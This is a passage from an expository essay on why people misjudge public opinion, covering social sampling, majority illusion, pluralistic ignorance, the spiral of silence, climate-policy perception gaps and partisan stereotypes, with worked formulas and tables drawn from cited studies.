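so small shares would come out too high and large ones too low, much as they do with rescaling. For the carbon tax that 67 percent of Americans supported, the average guess would be 56 percent. The actual average was 36.6. False consensus can explain why supporters and opponents of a policy disagree about public opinion, but it can't explain why a majority would take itself for a minority.

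### Extrapolating from a social circle

Most people can judge the public from more than their own choices, because they also know how their relatives, friends and colleagues live. *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments* (Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp, 2012) proposed that people answer questions about the population by recalling this *social circle* and extrapolating from it. The theory was tested on a representative panel in the Netherlands. In the first wave, 1,646 people reported their own position on ten matters, such as wealth, work stress and number of friends, and estimated how the Dutch population was spread over the seven levels of each scale. Three months later, 1,416 of them estimated the same spread for their social circle, defined as adults they had met face to face at least twice that year.

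The researchers' formula for the guess about the population is

guess = s × (c − m) + m

Here c is the percentage of the person's circle at a given level, and m is the average percentage per level, which is 14.3 when there are seven levels. The number s, which ranges from 0 to 1, determines how much of the circle's unevenness remains in the guess. If 10 percent of someone's circle have the lowest income and s is 0.5, the guess is 12.1 percent. This closely resembles rescaling, but it starts from what a person sees among acquaintances, which may itself be far from the truth.

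The average of the reports about social circles was closer to the real Dutch population than the average of the direct guesses about it. People therefore seem to know their own circles fairly well but lose accuracy when they extrapolate to the whole population. Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin report in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends* that asking people how their social circles will vote predicts elections better than asking how they will vote themselves. This also suggests that people know their circles well.

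In a later version of the model, people try to correct for having unrepresentative friends. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp's *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment* (2018) gives an example with two parties, Red and Blue, where 60 percent of the population votes Red. Because of *homophily*, the tendency of people to be connected to others like themselves, 72 percent of a Red voter's circle votes Red. When asked about the country, she sets aside the 10 percent of her circle who are most like her, all of them Red voters, which leaves 62 Red voters out of 90, or 69 percent. She then fails to recall a tenth of those Red voters, which lowers her guess to 62 percent.

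The same calculation, with the same degree of homophily, gives a Blue voter a circle that is 42 percent Red. Without homophily, everyone's circle would be 60 percent Red.

| Social circles | Red voter's guess of the Red share (%) | Blue voter's guess of the Red share (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily (72% Red for Red voters, 42% for Blue voters) | 62 | 42 | +20 |
| No homophily (60% Red for everyone) | 50 | 60 | −10 |

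With homophily, Red voters think the Red party is more popular than Blue voters do, which is false consensus. Without homophily, Red voters think it is *less* popular than Blue voters do, which psychologists call *false uniqueness*. This happens because voters reason the same way in both rows, discounting people like themselves even when their circle no longer contains too many of them.

The wording of a question can also reverse the effect. If people forget some of the cases they try to recall, they will underestimate whichever group the question names. Suppose half of someone's circle smokes and the person recalls 80 percent of the relevant cases. They will say 40 percent when asked how many people smoke, but also when asked how many do not, which implies that 60 percent smoke. In *False Consensus About False Consensus*, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013) asked 104 people online about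 ten characteristics in three different formats. People who had lacked money for food in the past year showed false uniqueness when they estimated how many people were in their position, and false consensus when they estimated how many were not. Only about 19 participants had lacked money for food, and they were divided among the three formats, so the evidence for this reversal comes from very few people. The pattern across all ten characteristics is more convincing, and it fitted the simulations of forgetting.

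A person's social circle may now include people they know only online. Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2024), in *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling*, found that people give online contacts less weight than offline ones when they judge social statistics. An unrepresentative set of online contacts may therefore distort their estimates less than its size suggests.

### What network structure adds

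Even people who remember their contacts perfectly and give them equal weight can get a distorted picture, because some people have far more contacts than others. In a network of five people, for example, one person, the hub, might know the other four, who know only the hub. If only the hub holds view A, its actual share is 20 percent. But the other four each see A among 100 percent of their contacts, while the hub sees it among none, so the average share the five people see is 80 percent.

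If one of the four outer people holds A instead, the actual share is still 20 percent, but the average share that people see among their contacts falls to 5 percent, because the hub sees A in one contact out of four and everyone else sees it in none.

The two averages differ because the four outer people see only the hub. A person's weight in the average of what people see is the sum, over their contacts, of 1 divided by the number of people each contact knows. The hub has four contacts who each know one person, so its weight is 4 × 1 = 4. Each outer person has one contact, who knows four people, so their weight is 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. If everyone in a network has the same number of contacts, every weight is 1 and the average of what people see equals the true average, however the views are distributed.

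In *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* (2016), Lerman, Yan and Wu used the term *majority illusion* for cases where a rare trait looks common to many people because well-connected people have it. They studied simulated networks and real ones, such as the links between political blogs, and counted how many members would see a rare trait in more than half of their contacts. The illusion was strongest when some members had far more contacts than others, the best-connected members had the trait, and those members were mostly linked to poorly connected ones, as in a star-shaped network. The researchers assigned the trait to network members themselves and did not ask anyone to guess how common it was, so their results show only what people in such positions would see.

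Unlike false consensus, the majority illusion could in principle make a majority think it is a minority. Opponents of a carbon tax might look numerous if they were better connected than its supporters, but finding out whether they are would require data on people's contacts. People are less prone to the illusion if they count themselves as well as their contacts. In the star, each of the four outer people would then see an even split.

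Homophily has a different effect, which depends on the size of the group. The smaller a minority is, the more its members overestimate it and the less everyone else underestimates it, in percentage points. In the earlier example, Red voters' circles were 72 percent Red in a country that was 60 percent Red. The difference was 12 points out of a possible 40, or 0.3 of the maximum. If h is this fraction, m is the minority's actual share, and everyone has the same number of contacts, the minority makes up m + h × (1 − m) of its own members' contacts and m × (1 − h) of the majority's. With h at 0.3, a minority of 10 percent makes up 37 percent of its own members' contacts and 7 percent of the majority's. For a minority of 40 percent, the figures are 58 and 28 percent.

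*Homophily and minority-group size explain perception biases in social networks* (Lee, Karimi and colleagues, 2019) models how people misjudge group sizes when they judge from their own contacts, in networks where some people have more contacts than others. Where people prefer contacts from their own group, the minority overestimates its own size and the majority underestimates the size of the minority. Where people prefer contacts from the other group, both errors reverse. The model's predictions agreed well with calculations on six real networks and with a survey in several countries. Both false consensus and false uniqueness can therefore come from the structure of the network, without any bias in people's reasoning.

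However, homophily leaves much of the error about group sizes unexplained. It can explain why Black respondents in the YouGov survey estimated the Black population to be larger than other respondents did. But it should have made the other respondents guess less than the actual 12 percent, and they guessed more than three times that.

### From the neighbourhood to the nation

If people extrapolate from their acquaintances, the make-up of their circle should matter most for guesses about places where their acquaintances are typical, such as their own neighbourhood, and least for guesses about the whole country. Eminente and colleagues tested this in May and June 2024 with an online survey that asked 866 Americans how many people of colour they think there are and who is in their social circle. They counted a guess as too high if it exceeded the census figure by more than a tenth of that figure.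 The table shows the percentage of respondents who guessed too high at each level.

| Respondents | Neighbourhood | City | State | Nation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, all | 37 | 37 | 52 | 53 |
| White, with people of colour in their circle | 39 | 40 | 53 | 52 |
| White, with none | 28 | 27 | 49 | 54 |
| Of colour, all | 48 | 37 | 50 | 63 |
| Of colour, with white people in their circle | 48 | 35 | 50 | 61 |
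| Of colour, with none | 45 | 48 | 50 | 76 |

White respondents fit the prediction well. Those who had people of colour in their circle were 11 points more likely to overestimate their numbers in the neighbourhood and 13 points more likely in the city, but the difference shrank to 4 points for the state and disappeared for the nation. Respondents of colour did not fit the prediction, since whether they knew any white people made little difference to their guesses about the neighbourhood, where it should have mattered most, but a 15-point difference to their guesses about the nation. Someone who knows only people of colour could well extrapolate and overestimate their numbers nationally, but then it is odd that the neighbourhood guesses hardly differ. Few respondents of colour are likely to have had no white contacts, so the 76 percent may be a rough figure.

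The study's p-values don't help us judge which differences are real. The researchers resampled their data 1,000 times and then treated each resample as a separate observation when comparing them, which makes even tiny differences look highly significant. With 544 white respondents and 322 respondents of colour, a difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The differences of 11 points for the neighbourhood and 10 for the nation are therefore probably real, but the 2-point difference for the state could easily be chance.

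White respondents' guesses about the nation were more closely related to what they said about the news than to whom they knew. Among those who thought that more than half of news coverage was about people of colour, 68 percent overestimated people of colour's share of the national population, compared with 40 percent of those who thought it was less than half. For guesses about the neighbourhood, the figures were 37 and 34 percent. Eminente and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on the media when they lack experience of their own. But respondents also estimated the amount of coverage themselves, and someone who overestimates a group's share of the population may overestimate its share of the news for the same reason. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

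If uncertainty explains part of the rise in estimates from the neighbourhood to the nation, the format of the questions probably made the rise larger. Respondents gave separate percentages for white, Hispanic, Black, Asian and other people, and the researchers added up the last four to get the share of people of colour. A respondent who had no idea of the figures and divided the country evenly among the five groups would put that share at 80 percent.

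## When people hide their views

In 1931 the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport reported a survey of American college students. Most of the white fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities, yet they consistently voted against it. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research since then, most members favoured admission but thought they were in the minority, so the policy of exclusion stayed.

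Katz and Allport called this *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. If the fraternity members had assumed that others thought as they did, most of them would have been right. Asking a few friends would also have helped, if they had answered honestly. The mistake can last because people conceal a view, others assume from their silence that they do not hold it, and everyone then has a reason to keep quiet.

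### Segregation and student drinking

The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found a similar mistake on a national scale. In a 1968 survey, fewer than one in five white Americans favoured strict racial segregation, but almost half thought that most white people did. Rescaling doesn't explain why they guessed a majority, because with a gamma of 0.3 and a prior of 50 percent, it turns an accurate impression of 20 percent into a guess of only 40 percent. False consensus doesn't fit well either, because segregationists overestimated how many people agreed with them, but opponents of segregation underestimated how many shared their view.

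These figures don't prove that opponents of segregation were hiding their views, because white opinion had changed fast. The share of white Americans who thought Black and white children should go to the same schools rose from 30 percent in 1942 to more than 85 percent in 1977. Anyone whose impression of public opinion was fifteen years out of date would have been badly wrong even if everybody had been candid.

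Some segregationists may also have hidden their views from interviewers. Berinsky used the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey, to show that polls overstated support for school integration. The same methods predicted the result of New York's racially charged 1989 mayoral election better than polls from the preceding weeks. White Americans in 1968 may therefore have judged their neighbours' views more accurately than the survey suggests. But for segregationists to have been a majority, at least three in five of them would have had to hide their views from interviewers.

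A campus is a better place to look for concealment, since students see each other every day. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of how students at Princeton University felt about drinking. On an 11-point scale of comfort with campus drinking habits, students rated themselves 5.3 on average and the average student 7.0. The guess of 7.0 is further from the middle of the scale than the students' own average, so hedging toward the middle can't explain the gap. Students also thought their friends were more comfortable than they were themselves, so a lack of contact can't explain it either. Some may have played down their own comfort to make a good impression on the researchers.

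The misperception may also have changed students' own attitudes. Over a semester, men's attitudes about drinking moved toward the norm they had imagined, while women's did not. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, had some first-year students discuss pluralistic ignorance and others discuss making decisions when alcohol is around. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second.

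### Why people believe each other's silence

People who are hiding something themselves can still think that everyone else is being open. Miller and another psychologist, Cathy McFarland, studied people who were confused about an assignment but did not ask the experimenter for help. The participants said fear of embarrassment had stopped them, but they thought the others had kept quiet because they understood. People feel their own embarrassment but can't see anyone else's, so they may come to believe that such fears affect them more than they affect others. In a later study, Black and white students made the same mistake about friendship. Each group said it wanted more contact with the other but held back for fear of rejection, and each thought the other group held back because it wasn't interested.

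People also overestimate how much their feelings show. Someone who laughs weakly at a racist joke may think their disapproval was obvious, when the others noticed only another person laughing.

Pluralistic ignorance can arise even when nobody hides their views, if the most visible members of a group are unrepresentative. At Vassar, a liberal American college, students in the early 1970s thought their peers were more liberal than they were, apparently because the most liberal students and teachers were the most vocal. Prison guards have overestimated how hardline other guards are, and hardline guards were the most likely to appoint themselves spokesmen. News coverage can have the same effect. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) suggest that if the media often report discrimination but rarely report how many people support diversity, audiences will conclude that most Americans care little about it.

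The right remedy depends on why people misjudge what others think. Meeting more people corrects an impression that came from a loud few. It doesn't help if those people are also pretending to accept the norm, and may make things worse, because each new acquaintance seems to confirm it.

### Thresholds for speaking out

People sometimes go beyond silence and publicly state a view they do not hold because they expect others to penalize them for honesty. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*. His theory starts from the idea that people differ in how many others must speak up before they will be honest. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* describes a *threshold sequence*, which ranks people by how many dissidents they would have to see before revealing their own dissent.

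In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 60 privately oppose the mayor. Each opponent has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before they will. The boldest has a threshold of 0, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to the most timid, who has a threshold of 59. The first person speaks, which prompts the second, and those two prompt the third, until all 60 have spoken.

Now suppose the boldest opponent is slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 1 instead of 0. Everyone is then waiting for someone else to speak first, so nobody speaks, and the mayor appears to have the whole town's support.

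The general rule is simple. Let F(n) be the number of opponents whose threshold is n or lower. Once n people have spoken, F(n) people are willing to speak, so the protest grows until it reaches the first n at which

F(n) = n

In the first case F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2 and so on, and F(n) does not equal n until n is 60. In the second case F(0) is 0, so the protest never starts. A gap at a higher threshold stops the protest later. If the first case is changed only by raising one person's threshold from 10 to 11, F(10) is 10 and the protest ends with 10 people. A poll that everyone answered honestly would show 60 percent opposition in all three cases, but counting protesters would give 60, 0 or 10 percent.

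Kuran used this reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise people. Kuran (1989) notes that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall in 1979, and that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was surprised. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article on Eastern Europe, argues that citizens hid their dislike of communist rule and so misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. Once enough of them lost their fear, opposition could grow very quickly.

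The theory's weakness is that nobody can observe the thresholds in advance. It explains why a revolution could come as a surprise, but an outsider can't tell whether people are quiet because they are content or because they are afraid. Evidence that comes out after a revolution is also doubtful, since people who liked the old government then have a reason to hide that they did.

*Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the first speaker, using a mathematical model without thresholds. Everyone in the model privately knows the same truth. Each person dislikes both differing from their contacts and departing from the truth, and changes what they say only if the change makes neither of these worse. If everyone is repeating the same falsehood, nobody moves toward the truth,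 because doing so would mean disagreeing with their contacts. Luo and colleagues prove that no pattern of contacts can guarantee that the truth comes out if nobody says it at the start. In their simulations, the truth spread best when people had only a moderate number of contacts and these were well mixed. People are surely more willing than this to accept a little disapproval in order to be a little more honest, so the model probably exaggerates how stable a shared falsehood is.

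### The spiral of silence

Kuran's examples mostly involve governments that can punish dissent. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann thought that fear of isolation could have similar effects in a democracy. The West German election of 1965 puzzled her. AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence* recounts that the two main parties were level in voting intentions, while expectations of who would win swung sharply.

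In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), Noelle-Neumann proposed that people constantly watch which views are gaining ground. They speak up when they think their side is winning and fall silent when they think it is losing. The losing side then looks even weaker, so more of its supporters fall silent. Some people, whom she called the "hard core", speak up regardless. To test the theory, she asked people to imagine a long train journey with a stranger and say whether they would discuss a contentious issue.

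A majority can also fall silent. *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (2020) presents a model in which people learn from the reactions they get. If the minority is tightly connected and vocal, members of the majority get more challenges than support when they speak up, so they gradually stop, even though most people agree with them.

On average, studies find that feeling outnumbered has a small effect on whether people speak up. Matthes, Knoll and Sikorski pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) and found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people saw for their view and whether they expressed it. Two earlier meta-analyses had also found small effects. If half of the people in a study feel outnumbered and half of all participants speak up, a correlation of 0.10 means that 55 percent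 of those who feel they are in the majority speak, compared with 45 percent of those who feel outnumbered. At those rates, if 40 percent of a town hold a view and everyone knows it is the minority view, they will make up about 35 percent of the people heard.

The largest correlation, 0.34, was for conversations with family, friends or neighbours about issues that people experience directly. With a correlation that strong, the same 40 percent would make up only 25 percent of the people heard. People may therefore be less candid with the acquaintances whose views they use to judge public opinion.

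The effect was no weaker online. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of 12 political communities on Reddit and received 439 responses. They used a language model to suggest topics that the rules allowed but members were likely to disagree about, which active members then checked. People who thought they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1 percent of the time and were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. They were less likely to silence themselves in communities they saw as diverse, and more likely to do so where moderators were strict. These results are based on what members said they would do on topics chosen to divide them, so they are probably weak evidence about ordinary conversation.

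Critics think most studies have tested the theory badly. Thurre, Gale and Staerklé (2019), in *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism*, object that researchers usually survey people only once and ask whether they would speak up in an imaginary situation. An earlier review they cite found that 28 of 32 such studies ignored the timing of the test or got it wrong. A spiral takes time, so a single survey can miss one that has not started or has already finished. The small correlations are therefore weak evidence against large effects over many years, but there isn't much evidence for them either.

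### Climate policy as a test case

Climate policy is a good place to check how far hidden views can explain a perception gap, because the surveys are large and the gaps are wide. In 2021 and 2022, the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk had the polling company Gallup survey 129,902 people in 125 countries. Interviewers asked people whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 others in their country would. Worldwide, 69 percent said they would, while the average guess was 43 percent. Those willing to give were a majority in 114 of the countries, but the economists told Evans (2024), in an interview for *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*, that most people in 110 countries thought they were a minority.

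The survey by Sparkman and colleagues found an even wider gap in the United States for the carbon tax, and similar gaps for other policies. Sixty-six percent of Americans supported the Green New Deal, a package of climate and jobs measures, but the average guess was 37.9 percent. Sixty-six percent also supported requiring fully renewable electricity, but the average guess was 39.5 percent. Residents of every state guessed too low. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, as false consensus predicts, but Democrats also thought supporters were a minority.

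People judged opinion on climate policies no more accurately in their own state than in the whole country. They should have judged their own state better if their errors came from distance from other people. Concealment could explain this, since neighbours can hide their views as well as strangers can, but so could a general habit of assuming that climate policies are unpopular. People's answers about different policies were also closely related, as if they applied one impression of the public to every policy.

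Andre and his colleagues, like Sparkman and colleagues, call their results pluralistic ignorance, a term for the pattern of errors, whatever its cause. The abstract of *Sources of Pluralistic Ignorance*, a review, groups the possible causes into the information people have, the mental shortcuts they use, and what they want to believe. Hiding one's views affects only the information people have.

### What people say and what they do

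The five experiments by Tiede, Maur and Betsch, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2026, compare attitudes with actions. In the WWF experiment described earlier, 37 percent promised to donate and 4 percent did; participants' guesses were 34 and 23 percent, respectively. In another, people could join or fund a legal complaint against the German government over its climate policy. In a third, participants could do a tedious online task that earned money for WWF, and estimated how much of it others had done. They also reported their own habits and their views on eight climate policies, then guessed other people's.

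Milligan reports that these participants underestimated support for popular policies and overestimated support for unpopular, restrictive ones. They also underestimated how common the more widespread climate-friendly habits were and overestimated rarer ones. Supporters' fear of speaking up can't easily explain this pattern. If supporters were hiding their views, people should underestimate support most for unpopular policies, but these participants overestimated it. In the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published*, Tiede concludes that the way people estimate proportions in general could explain part of what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance.

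The last two experiments tested whether correcting the error changes behaviour. Participants were told that 68 percent of people were willing to give 1 percent of their income, that 4 percent had done so, or neither figure. Those told the first figure said they were more willing to donate than those told neither, but those told the second did not. Actual donations did not clearly differ between the three groups.

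This doesn't rule out a modest effect. If about 4 percent of people donate anyway, an experiment needs roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 6 percent. Three such groups would include more people than all five experiments combined. Madalina Vlasceanu, a Stanford researcher who was not involved, told Milligan that people may need to hear the message repeatedly or see the norm for themselves, and that learning about the norm may affect visible actions such as protesting more than private donations. The results do show that a change in people's stated intentions is poor evidence of a change in their behavior.

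Stated willingness is linked to actual giving, however. In an American sample that Andre and his colleagues used to check their question, people who said they would give 1 percent of their income donated 43 percent more to a climate charity than the others.

### How much of the climate gap needs silence

Hedging toward 50 percent explains a large part of both gaps. With the gamma of 0.3 used earlier, someone with an accurate impression of 69 percent would guess 56 percent, which accounts for half of the 26-point gap in the global survey. For the carbon tax, the same calculation accounts for 12 of the 30 points. Stronger hedging could not fully close either gap.

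The global survey also allows a more direct test, because in 11 of its 125 countries no more than half of the population was willing to contribute. People who hedged toward 50 percent should have guessed about right or too high in those countries, but on average people guessed too low in all 125. Participants in Tiede's first experiment also guessed too low, at 34 percent when the true figure was 37.

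The rescaling formula fits much better with a lower typical value. The last column of the table shows its estimates if people expect only a third of the public to support a typical climate measure and hedge heavily toward that figure.

| View or action | Actual share (%) | Mean guess (%) | Hedging toward 50%, γ = 0.3 (%) | Hedging toward 33%, γ = 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to WWF | 4 | 23 | 28 | 23 |
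| Said they would donate to WWF | 37 | 34 | 46 | 34 |
| Green New Deal, US | 66 | 38 | 55 | 40 |
| Fully renewable electricity, US | 66 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Carbon tax, US | 67 | 37 | 55 | 40 |
| Would give 1% of income, 125 countries | 69 | 43 | 56 | 40 |
| Wind and solar on public land, US | 80 | 43 | 60 | 43 |

The numbers in the last column match the first two rows because gamma and the prior were chosen to fit those rows. The other five rows are a fairer test, though not a demanding one, since their actual shares are all between 66 and 80 percent and any rule that predicted about 40 percent would do well. Still, people seem to have a low general expectation of the public and adjust it only a little for each question. Why they expect a third rather than a half still needs explaining.

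Silence alone probably doesn't explain why Americans underestimate support for a carbon tax. Suppose supporters, believing themselves outnumbered, spoke half as often as opponents. This is about the size of the effect on Reddit and of the strongest effect in the meta-analysis. Supporters would still make up half of the people heard. To make up only the 36.6 percent that Americans guessed, they would have to speak less than a third as often as opponents. If listeners also hedged toward 50 percent with a gamma of 0.3, supporters would have to speak about one-thirteenth as often, which is hard to believe in a country where politicians and celebrities campaign for climate policy.

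Other explanations for the low expectation don't require anyone to hide their views. Andre and his colleagues told Evans that the media have given a few sceptics a lot of attention, and that people may take slow progress on climate change as a sign that others don't care. Sparkman and colleagues found larger errors among Americans who lived in more conservative places or followed conservative news, even after allowing for their own politics. The researchers also suggest that people's idea of what the public thinks may be out of date, as it may have been for segregation. People in the global survey may also have guessed low because they doubted other people's promises, as mentioned earlier.

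The evidence that silence causes the error is mixed. In the experiments by Tiede and his colleagues, people who more often discussed climate change gave higher estimates of other people's support. That fits the explanation, but people who talk about the climate probably also care about it more and have friends who do. Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025), in *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, found the same error among people who attend international meetings on the environment and presumably discuss it often.

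Silence probably somewhat lowers people's estimates of how many others share a view, and it may matter more where speaking up is riskier, as it was for Saudi men who privately supported women's right to work outside the home. For climate policy, people's tendency to hedge their guesses toward the middle explains about half of the gap between actual and estimated support. Nobody has yet measured how much of the rest comes from people keeping their views to themselves.

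## Why political opponents look more extreme than they are

The climate surveys asked people about the public as a whole. People can also be wrong about who belongs to the opposing political party, what its members believe, and what those members think of their opponents. For example, a Republican might overestimate how many Democrats are in a labor union, how many want open borders, and how much Democrats dislike Republicans.

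### Stereotyping by contrast

People tend to think of a group in terms of whatever sets it apart from others. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. In the model, a person who judges a group gives too much weight to traits that are more common in that group than in a comparison group. How strongly a trait stands out depends on a ratio:

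ratio = Pr(c | g) / Pr(c | not g)

Here Pr(c | g) is the share of the group that has trait c, and Pr(c | not g) is the share of the comparison group that has it.

Suppose 6 percent of Democrats and 2 percent of Republicans have some trait. Democrats are three times as likely to have it, so it stands out in people's picture of a Democrat, even though 94 percent of Democrats don't have it. A trait shared by 60 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans describes far more Democrats, but it does less to distinguish them because they are only 1.2 times as likely as Republicans to have it.

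This could distort a guess if, for example, someone multiplied each share by its ratio and then scaled the results to add up to 100 percent. For Democrats with the trait, 6 × 3 is 18. For Democrats without it, the ratio is 94/98, and 94 × 94/98 is about 90. The guess is 18 out of 108, or 17 percent. The same rule turns the Republicans' 2 percent into 0.6 percent, so a real difference of 4 points becomes an imagined difference of 16. The rule is only an illustration, but it shows how stereotyping by contrast differs from rescaling, which would raise both figures.

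Stereotypes such as that of Democrats as union members contain some truth, because the trait is more common among Democrats than among Republicans. They also depend on the comparison group. People may think of union members when they compare Democrats with Republicans, but perhaps not when they compare Democrats with a socialist party.

People may misjudge political priorities in the same way. In a survey of 5,005 people by More in Common, an organisation that studies political division, Americans thought that Democrats' top two priorities were abortion and LGBT and transgender policy (Deseret News, 2024). LGBT and transgender policy came 14th among the priorities that Democrats themselves reported. A cause that sets one party apart is probably easier to remember than a concern that both parties share, such as the economy.

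### Who belongs to each party

Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, surveyed 1,000 Americans through YouGov in March 2015. Respondents estimated what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to four groups that people associate with that party. The actual shares came from two large national surveys done in 2012. Most respondents guessed too high for each of the eight groups.

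| Group | Actual share (%) | Mean guess (%) | Guess by its own party (%) | Guess by the other party (%) | Hedging toward 50%, γ = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are Black | 24 | 42 | 39 | 46 | 41 |
| Democrats in a union | 11 | 39 | 37 | 44 | 34 |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6 | 32 | 29 | 38 | 31 |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 9 | 29 | 25 | 36 | 33 |
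| Republicans earning over $250,000 | 2 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 24 |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 |
| Republicans who live in the South | 36 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 46 |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 21 | 39 | 38 | 44 | 40 |

All eight groups are minorities within their party, so stereotyping and rescaling would both lead people to guess too high. The last column applies the rescaling formula with the same illustrative values as before, and its results are close to the mean guesses for most groups. The actual shares average 18 percent, the guesses 38 percent and the formula's results 37 percent, so ordinary hedging could account for nearly all of the average error. The clear exception is rich Republicans, for whom the mean guess was 14 percentage points higher than the formula's result.

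People were also badly wrong about their own party. Democrats overestimated the Democratic groups by an average of 20 points, and Republicans overestimated them by 29. Republicans overestimated the Republican groups by 15 points, and Democrats by 21. Dislike of the other party can't explain errors that its own supporters also make. It might explain why people's errors about their opponents were larger, but people also know fewer of their opponents and so have more reason to hedge their guesses.

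Careless answers can't explain much of the error, although *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* also found them to be common. If random answers average 50 percent, 58 percent of the sample would have had to answer at random to raise the mean guess for the share of Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual from 6 to 32 percent. The median guesses were only a few points lower than the means.

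Ahler and Sood tested several other explanations in an experiment with 382 people recruited online. To test whether people were exaggerating to express their feelings about a party, the researchers offered some participants five cents for each answer within five percentage points of the truth. Their guesses were no more accurate. To test whether people simply didn't know how common each group was, the researchers first showed other participants the group's share of all American adults. These participants guessed higher than those who had not seen the figures, perhaps partly because they answered with sliders. On average, they guessed that 39 percent of Republicans earned over $250,000. People don't seem to work out that if 2 percent of adults earned that much and a third of adults were Republicans, no more than 6 percent of Republicans could earn that much.

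The best evidence for stereotyping comes from participants who had to divide each party into categories that added up to 100 percent. They underestimated groups that don't fit a party's image. They thought that 19 percent of Republicans earned under $50,000 (actually 41), that 16 percent of Republicans were aged 18 to 39 (actually 33), and that 42 percent of Democrats were white (actually 60). Hedging, or guessing closer to an even split, might explain the last figure, because 42 lies between 60 and the 25 percent that an even split among four racial categories would give. It doesn't explain the figure for young Republicans well, because an even split by age would put more than 16 percent in each age band unless there were at least seven bands. The sample was small, with only about 50 people answering for each party.

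Hedging also doesn't explain who makes the largest errors. Marghetis and colleagues found that people with less political knowledge hedge more, so if hedging caused the errors, people who ignore politics should be the least accurate. But in the YouGov survey, the people who followed public affairs most closely had the most exaggerated beliefs about seven of the eight groups. Ahler and Sood suspect this is because these people see more of the media's images of each party, though a correlation can't establish that.

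People who misjudge who belongs to a party also tend to misjudge what its members want. In a separate survey of Californians, those who most overestimated the share of Republicans belonging to stereotypically Republican groups also estimated Republicans' support for conservative positions to be 13 percentage points higher than did those whose estimates were least exaggerated.

### What the other side believes

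In the week after the 2018 midterm elections, More in Common surveyed 2,100 American adults through YouGov for *The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019). Democrats and Republicans each said whether they agreed with their own set of seven statements, then estimated how many of the other party's voters agreed with the other set. On average, both sides thought about 55 percent of their opponents held extreme views, when the actual figure was about 30 percent.

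The researchers used "extreme" in an unusual sense, for views that the other party would consider extreme, so a Republican who denied that Donald Trump was "a flawed person" counted as extreme on that question. More in Common acknowledges that the size of the error also depends on the choice of statements. Democrats thought that 52 percent of Republicans believed properly controlled immigration could be good for America, when 85 percent did. But they thought that 44 percent of Republicans believed people were right to worry about climate change, which was only two points below the actual figure of 46 percent.

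The accurate guesses may have come more from people answering near the middle of the scale than from knowledge. Democrats' seven average guesses all lay between 41 and 52 percent, while the actual figures ranged from 46 to 85. On nearly every question, most people in each party rejected the extreme position, so an answer near 50 made opponents look too extreme. A respondent who answered 50 every time would have overestimated extremism by 16 points among Republicans and 21 among Democrats. Independents' guesses were close to this, at 47 percent for Republicans and 49 percent for Democrats.

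This also affects one of the survey's best-known findings, that people disengaged from politics were the most accurate. Yudkin and his colleagues take that finding as a sign that the errors don't come only from difficulty with numbers. But the four less ideological groups in their analysis, which include the disengaged, had an average gap of 16 points, about what someone would get by always answering 50. These groups may have been less wrong because they had no strong impression of either party.

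The most committed partisans did have a strong but wrong impression of their opponents. The survey's most left-wing group thought that only 26 percent of Republicans believed that many Muslims are good Americans, when 70 percent did. Its most conservative group thought that only 29 percent of Democrats opposed completely open borders, when 71 percent did. Hedging toward 50 percent or answering at random can't explain estimates this far below 50 percent when the true figures are well above it.

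A newer survey found this kind of error on one side only. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a survey of 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans about their environmental attitudes, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher scores are more favourable to the environment. Republicans averaged 3.73, but Democrats estimated 2.16, which is on the wrong side of the midpoint. Republicans were nearly right about Democrats, estimating 3.96 when the actual average was 4.15. Some Republicans may have overstated their concern for the environment, but the overstatement would have to be very large to explain a gap of 1.57 points.

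### What the other side thinks of us

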